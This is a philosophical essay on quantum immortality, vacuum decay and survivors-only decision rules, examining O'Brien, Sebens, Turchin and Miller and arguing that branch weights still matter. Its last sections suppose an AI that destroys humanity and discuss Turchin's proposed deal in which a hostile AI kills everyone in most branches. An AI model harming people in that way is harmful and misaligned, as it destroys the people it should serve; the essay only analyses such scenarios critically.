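The Quantum Doomsday Lottery needs an imaginary device that either destroys the Earth completely or does nothing. Physicists have described a natural process, vacuum decay, that would behave this way. If it can happen at all, it will almost certainly not happen for an immensely long time. It matters to the debate because it would leave nobody injured, in mourning or waiting to learn their fate, which removes three common reasons for refusing a lethal gamble.

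### A bubble that gives no warning

In empty space, the quantum fields that produce particles have settled at a low energy, though perhaps not the lowest possible. Our vacuum may be like a ball in a hollow partway down a hill, where a barrier keeps it from rolling further. Coleman (1977) worked out how such a state would decay in *Fate of the false vacuum*. Quantum mechanics allows the field in a small region to tunnel through the barrier, creating a bubble of lower-energy "true" vacuum.

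The wall of the bubble costs energy, and the change inside releases it. If the wall costs σ per unit of area and the interior releases ε per unit of volume, a bubble of radius R has energy

4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

The two terms cancel when R = 3σ/ε, so a bubble of that size can appear without violating the conservation of energy. As it grows, the interior releases more energy than the wall requires, and the wall soon approaches the speed of light. The laws of physics that our lives depend on would no longer hold inside the bubble.

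Under the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, our vacuum is probably false but should last far longer than the present age of the universe. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) explains that whether the vacuum is false depends on the mass of the top quark, and that some measurements lie within about one standard deviation of the value at which the vacuum would be completely stable. Undiscovered particles could also change the answer. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 20 physicists, who gave an average probability of 45.6 percent that our vacuum is false, with individual answers from about 0 to 95 percent. Asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay of a false vacuum, 11 answered 0 percent and five answered 90 percent or more. The survey describes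 the near-term risk as vanishingly small.

Vacuum decay would meet all three of Tegmark's conditions. The trigger is a quantum event. The wall would cross a person's head in less than a billionth of a second, much faster than any nerve signal, and it would leave no injured survivors. No one could see it coming, because light from the bubble would arrive at almost the same time as the wall. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) calculates that, on one speculative theory, the chance of annihilation is at least one in 100 billion per year. At that minimum rate, a population of 7 billion would suffer an average of seven deaths per century, although the actual toll in any century would be either zero or everyone alive.

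### Does the theorem cover an empty branch?

Mark William O'Brien uses vacuum decay as his ideal case in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which *Synthese* accepted in 2025. He addresses "austere" Everettians, who believe in the quantum state and very little else, and counts Carroll, Wallace and perhaps Papineau among them. He argues that they can call survivors-only reasoning mistaken only if they add to their picture either a deep fact about which future person is really me or an objective fact about what it is rational to value.

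Deutsch and Wallace's theorem does not supply the second. It starts from a set of possible rewards and derives how an agent should weigh them, but it doesn't determine what belongs in the set. As far as her own experience is concerned, an agent who counts only survivors leaves oblivion out of the set rather than giving it a value of zero. In O'Brien's words, the proof "begins too late to adjudicate this fundamental conflict of values".

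He is right about the axioms as Wallace states them. Diachronic consistency requires an agent to agree with her successors, and she has none in an empty branch. If a single event either destroys everyone or leaves them better off, nobody alive afterward will wish it had not happened. Baker points out that people have preferences about the world after their deaths. Those preferences give most of us a reason to count the empty branch, but this agent has set them aside.

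The theorem does apply whenever somebody is alive to choose. In the earlier coin example, a survivors-only agent planned to refuse the lethal option, but his successor wanted it once the coin had landed. Both were alive when they formed these preferences, so the conflict arises whatever we say about empty branches.

The rule O'Brien defends ignores empty branches only when an agent assesses the value of her own experiences. Anything else she cares about still counts in every branch, and his main example is the grief of the people she leaves behind. Vacuum decay would leave no one to grieve, but parents also want their children to live. Suppose a woman values her own future experiences at 100 and her child's life at 50. A new technology would raise the first figure to 110 but destroy the world in branches of weight 0.999. Under O'Brien's rule, her experiences would then be worth 110 and her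 child's life 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, for a total of about 110. The total without the technology is 150, so she refuses it.

O'Brien defends leaving out the empty branches by distinguishing two questions. "What should I expect to happen?" covers every branch, and he accepts that weights answer it. "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" covers only branches with a successor. He compares the second to asking what kind of home you could give a child if you had one, which you can answer without considering futures in which you are childless. That is a sensible question, but deciding whether to have a child also requires thinking about your life without one. Likewise, what the survivors will experience is only part of what a person needs to know before accepting a gamble.

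### When does the doomed branch begin?

Sebens argued that if a doomed copy of the player exists even briefly, she can't be sure of surviving. O'Brien replies that vacuum decay may leave no such copy. Imagine a bubble formed five billion light-years away and is about to reach us. On one account of branching, the whole universe divided when the bubble formed, so there has been a doomed Earth and a safe one ever since. On another, branching spreads outward no faster than light. The division then reaches us at the same moment as the bubble, so no one is ever alive in the fatal branch to wonder about her fate. Sebens and Carroll hold that there is no fact about which account is correct.

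This weakens the delay argument, but it is also a problem for anyone who expects to survive. The two accounts describe the same physical events. Yet by Sebens's reasoning she may well be doomed if the universe divided long ago, while by O'Brien's she can be certain of finding herself alive if branching is local. Her expectations would depend on a choice of description that no fact can settle. An agent who follows branch weights doesn't have this problem, because the weight of the fatal branches is the same on both accounts.

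### The reactors that should have destroyed the world

O'Brien thinks that without the theorem and the delay argument, the two sides are left with different intuitions about oblivion. He tests these intuitions with a story in which, twenty years from now, engineers develop cheap, clean fusion reactors that soon supply almost all of humanity's energy. Later, physicists complete a fundamental theory that passes every test. It implies that the reactors create bubbles of true vacuum so often that everyone should expect to die within five minutes, yet the reactors have been running for more than twenty years.

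The physicists find no better explanation and conclude that many worlds is true, that the reactors constantly destroy humanity, and that the survivors are in the few branches where this has not happened yet. People who expect to die are terrified at first and want to close the reactors. But an immediate shutdown would cause famine and war, and a gradual one makes little sense if the world may end at any minute. Nothing happens, and the fear fades. Some people still believe they should expect to die but stop worrying about it, while the young grow up expecting to survive. Eventually, those who still want a shutdown look like fanatics.

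O'Brien admits that economic, social and psychological pressures produce this change, rather than better arguments. Still, he thinks that if no objective fact makes one attitude rational, we may prefer the one that people can live with over time. Carroll's horror of oblivion would not last in such a world, so O'Brien thinks it captures what people care about less well than the expectation of survival does. He also suggests that people who abandon this horror fail the test of diachronic consistency, since their preferences have changed.

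Measured by branch weight, almost no one survives to become calm. If the world has a half-life of five minutes, twenty years contain about 2.1 million half-lives, and the branches that still have people in them have a total weight of one divided by a number with about 633,000 digits. O'Brien acknowledges that the vast majority of a worried person's successors are dead, and says this makes it unclear how to apply diachronic consistency, but he then applies it only to the survivors. The survivors' agreement can't settle whether we should consult only them, because that is the question in dispute.

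A comment on LessWrong, *Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell*, gives a simpler reason to distrust their approval. Imagine a pill that causes violent diarrhea and makes whoever takes it believe that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who has taken the pill recommends it, but their recommendation is no reason for someone who hasn't taken it to do so. The reactors in O'Brien's story have a similar effect, because they leave only people who have had time to get used to them.

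Even if there were only one history and humanity had been absurdly lucky for twenty years, people would get used to the reactors in the same way, and each further five minutes would still carry a 50 percent risk of extinction. The story may show that people can't stay terrified for decades, which is a good reason not to recommend terror, but people can vote to close the reactors while calm.

Even someone who counts only survivors may be wrong to expect the reactors to keep running. Suppose that an improbable series of accidents shuts down every reactor within the first five minutes, in branches of weight 10⁻²⁰. After one day, the branches in which people are alive and the reactors are still running have a weight of 2⁻²⁸⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷. Survivors without power outweigh survivors with power by more than 10⁶⁶ to one, so an agent who averages over everyone alive at the end of the day should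 expect to lose power.

If she recalculates the average every five minutes, she gets the opposite answer. Over the first five minutes, the branches with working reactors have a weight of about 0.5, so she expects the power to stay on, and she expects the same in every later period. She should therefore expect the stable world in O'Brien's story only if she averages in steps. But then her expectations depend on how she divides up time.

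### Would decades of survival confirm many worlds?

The story also assumes that the inhabitants are right to treat their survival as evidence for many worlds. Papineau denies this, because a survivor learns that she herself is alive, which was no more likely on many worlds than on any other theory. O'Brien compares his argument to one about fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life would be impossible if certain physical constants were slightly different. One explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, and we could only find ourselves in one that allows life. The philosopher Roger White objects that other universes don't explain why *this* universe allows life. Papineau and White both insist on using the more specific evidence, "I survived" or "this universe allows life", instead of "someone survived" or "some universe does". O'Brien concludes that anyone who accepts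 one argument should accept the other. This would be awkward for Wallace, Carroll and Papineau, who have all indicated they find the many-universes explanation viable.

He adds an argument about identity. On Parfit's account, a successor is me if it has the right physical and psychological connections to me, and nothing further is required. If the survivor is my only successor, I learn nothing new when I learn that I am the survivor. I would learn something only if two people who were exactly alike had existed all along, one of them doomed, and I had now found out which one I was. David Lewis defended a view of this kind, but it requires a difference between the two people that no observation could detect, which an austere Everettian does not want to posit.

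This is a good objection to Papineau's wording, but Mallah reached the same conclusion by comparing survivors' share of all observers, which doesn't require any hidden difference between people. On both theories, people who have lived through twenty years of the reactors are an equally tiny share of all the observers we should expect. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, replies that Mallah considered too few rounds. If 200 people play repeated rounds with even odds, someone will probably survive the first seven or eight. After 20 rounds, a single world has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing any survivor, so Turchin would take a survivor as evidence of a much larger reality. He suggests a harmless version of the test, which is to see whether you live to about 140.

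Turchin asks whether any survivor exists, while Mallah asks how common survivors are. The existence of a survivor would favor many worlds if that were our only evidence. But under many worlds, every possible result of every experiment also exists in some branch, so if existence were enough, any freak result would be strong evidence for the theory. O'Brien would answer that a harmless experiment is different because the observer could have seen another result. That reply depends on treating the fatal branches as irrelevant to what the experimenter could have expected, and the same assumption leads to the conclusion that survival is certain.

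Twenty years of survival may instead show that the physicists in the story made a mistake. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warn that the Earth's long survival can't by itself show that doomsday catastrophes are rare, since observers only exist in places that have escaped them. They look at when the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but ours formed relatively late. From this they conclude, with 99.9 percent confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that their bound doesn't follow and that we can't infer anything about the rate from the Earth's age.

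*Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* also relies on dates. No observation could completely rule out a decaying universe, but observers who find themselves at a late enough time have strong statistical evidence against rapid decay. If the reactor theory were true, nearly all the time people spend living with reactors would, by weight, fall within the first hour. Someone in the twentieth year should therefore suspect an error in the theory, even if nobody can find it. An undetected error may be improbable, but it is vastly more probable than one in a number with 633,000 digits.

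A person who is certain of surviving can't reason this way. She would have expected the same twenty-year record whether the reactors were safe or deadly, so it gives her no evidence about their safety. The same would be true of any machine whose only danger was instant and complete destruction. This is a serious problem for her view, because a long record without accidents is one of our main reasons for trusting any technology.

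Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, asks a related question about the whole of history. Suppose life is so improbable that a single history would almost certainly contain none. Life's existence is then surprising if there is only one history, but unsurprising if there are many. Baxter concludes that rare life would be evidence for many histories, whether these are quantum branches or distant regions of space. If life is common, the argument gives no reason to believe in them.

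He connects this to the lack of any sign of life elsewhere. If a history contains λ independent origins of life on average, and λ is much less than 1, the chance of at least one origin is about λ. If there is at least one, the chance of a second is only about λ/2. So if λ is 0.001, life appears in about one history in a thousand, and about 99.95 percent of those histories have a single origin. We should then expect to be alone, whether there is one history or many.

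Baxter considers the objection that life-bearing branches have too little weight to explain anything. He accepts that weight determines what a typical observer should expect to see, and that the mere existence of a low-weight branch is usually poor evidence. But he thinks the question of why life exists at all is different. This distinction is easier to defend for the origin of life than for a lethal gamble, because nobody existed before life began to form expectations. Even if past survival did confirm many worlds, a person deciding whether to run the reactors for another day would still have to decide how much the fatal branches matter.

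### A guessed digit of π and an escape from AI

James Miller and Alexey Turchin apply quantum immortality to someone who believes that AI will probably destroy humanity. They ask how she should explain her survival if she is still alive decades from now. They first presented the puzzle on LessWrong, in *Quantum Immortality*, and later published it as a journal article (Turchin and Miller, 2025).

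The sleeper in their thought experiment has a 1/10 chance of having guessed the digit of π and, if he is wrong, a 1/128 chance that the seven coins will save him. By the ordinary rules of probability, if he wakes up, the chance that he guessed correctly is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 93.4%

This is not odd for someone who expects to die with the usual probability. His chance of waking is only about 10.7 percent, so waking is informative and raises his confidence in the guess from 10 percent to 93.4 percent.

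Now suppose he is certain that he will wake. Waking then gives him no new information, so he must be equally confident in his guess before and after he wakes. If he is 93.4 percent confident before going to sleep, he has apparently gained knowledge of π by arranging to be in danger. He could instead stay at 10 percent, reasoning that the coins will save him in some branch even if the guess is wrong. On waking, he would believe that the coins had probably saved him.

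We can test both answers with bets. If he looks up the digit before going to sleep, he will be right one time in ten, so 93.4 percent is far too high. To test the 10 percent answer, suppose ten people each guess a different digit. One is certain to be right and survives in every branch. The other nine survive with a weight of 1/128 each, or about 0.07 in total. By weight, 93.4 percent of the people who wake have guessed correctly, so 10 percent is far too low. One commenter on *Quantum Immortality* got the same two figures and concluded that the probability must jump on waking. If so, the man learned something by waking, so he should not have been certain the night before that he would wake. The puzzle is therefore better evidence against guaranteed survival than for any strange knowledge of π.

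Unlike the coin tosses, the digit of π is the same in every branch. (Another commenter pointed out that quantum noise in the brain might affect which digit he names, so his guess could vary between branches.) The difficulty of making advanced AI safe is presumably also the same in every branch.

With the same numbers, suppose a person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she is wrong about AI, and a 1/128 chance of a lucky escape if she is right. If she survives, she should be 93.4 percent sure that she was wrong. Miller and Turchin note that this matters to people who care about their reputation. Her warnings would look wise after a lucky escape, because everyone would see how close the disaster had been, but foolish if AI was never that dangerous. It could also affect how she invests, since her investments pay off for her only if she lives. Miller and Turchin suggest that AI companies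 might do best if the technology is as powerful as she fears and humanity is lucky.

A stranger idea is that future survival might already be affecting what we see. For instance, a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of AI chips and delay a catastrophe, so perhaps believers in quantum immortality should expect such a war. But the people in branches headed for disaster are alive now and can see that there has been no war. Whatever happens to them later can't reduce their share of the people who exist today.

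Vladimir Nesov, who had criticized quantum roulette on the same forum years before, commented that once we know the branches exist, there is no further fact about quantum immortality to settle. He said the remaining question is how to weigh a decision's consequences in all the branches. He thought ignoring a decline in weight was a bit like arguing that you needn't pay attention to the real world because all numbers exist and one of them encodes a complete description of you.

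### Plans for the branches that remain

Turchin had already proposed some practical uses for quantum immortality in 2018. He insisted that suicide was not one of them, and considered quantum immortality one of the strongest arguments against it. His main recommendation was cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If cryonics has a 0.1 percent chance of working, and the chance of living until 2100 without it is one in a million, then cryonics accounts for about 99.9 percent of the branches in which a person who signs up is alive in 2100. Turchin estimates that quantum immortality has about a 50 percent chance of being real, so he concludes that her subjective chance of success rises from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent.

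But signing up adds only 0.001 to the weight of the branches in which she is alive. The larger figure comes from leaving out the branches in which she stays dead. Cryonics might still be worth the price at a 0.1 percent chance of revival, but the many-worlds interpretation doesn't raise that chance.

Turchin applies the same reasoning to groups. If everyone aboard a submarine would die together, any crew member who finds herself alive will find the ship intact. He suggests that living near a likely nuclear target could similarly make a war less likely from the resident's point of view. But missiles would be launched in just as many branches, by weight, wherever the resident lived, and she would be dead in more of them if she lived near a target. For humanity as a whole, he regards survival in some branch as a "Plan D", to rely on only after prevention, refuges and leaving traces of our civilization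 have failed.

Turchin distinguishes "world-caring" values, which depend on how things go across all branches, from the values of someone who cares only about their own future experiences. He gives the example of a mother who needs $1,000 for her child's treatment. If she enters a lottery that kills the losers and gives her a 1 in 10 chance of winning, then in nine tenths of the branches, by weight, the child has neither the treatment nor a mother.

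Turchin's proposal for a hostile AI ignores this distinction. Humanity would offer the AI a deal in which it kills everyone instantly with weight 0.99 and leaves everyone unharmed, or even helps them, with weight 0.01. He thinks this would satisfy both sides, because the AI gets 99 percent of what it wants and humanity survives somewhere. But if humans valued only the surviving branches, they would consider a weight of one in a billion just as good, so the AI would have no reason to offer as much as 0.01.
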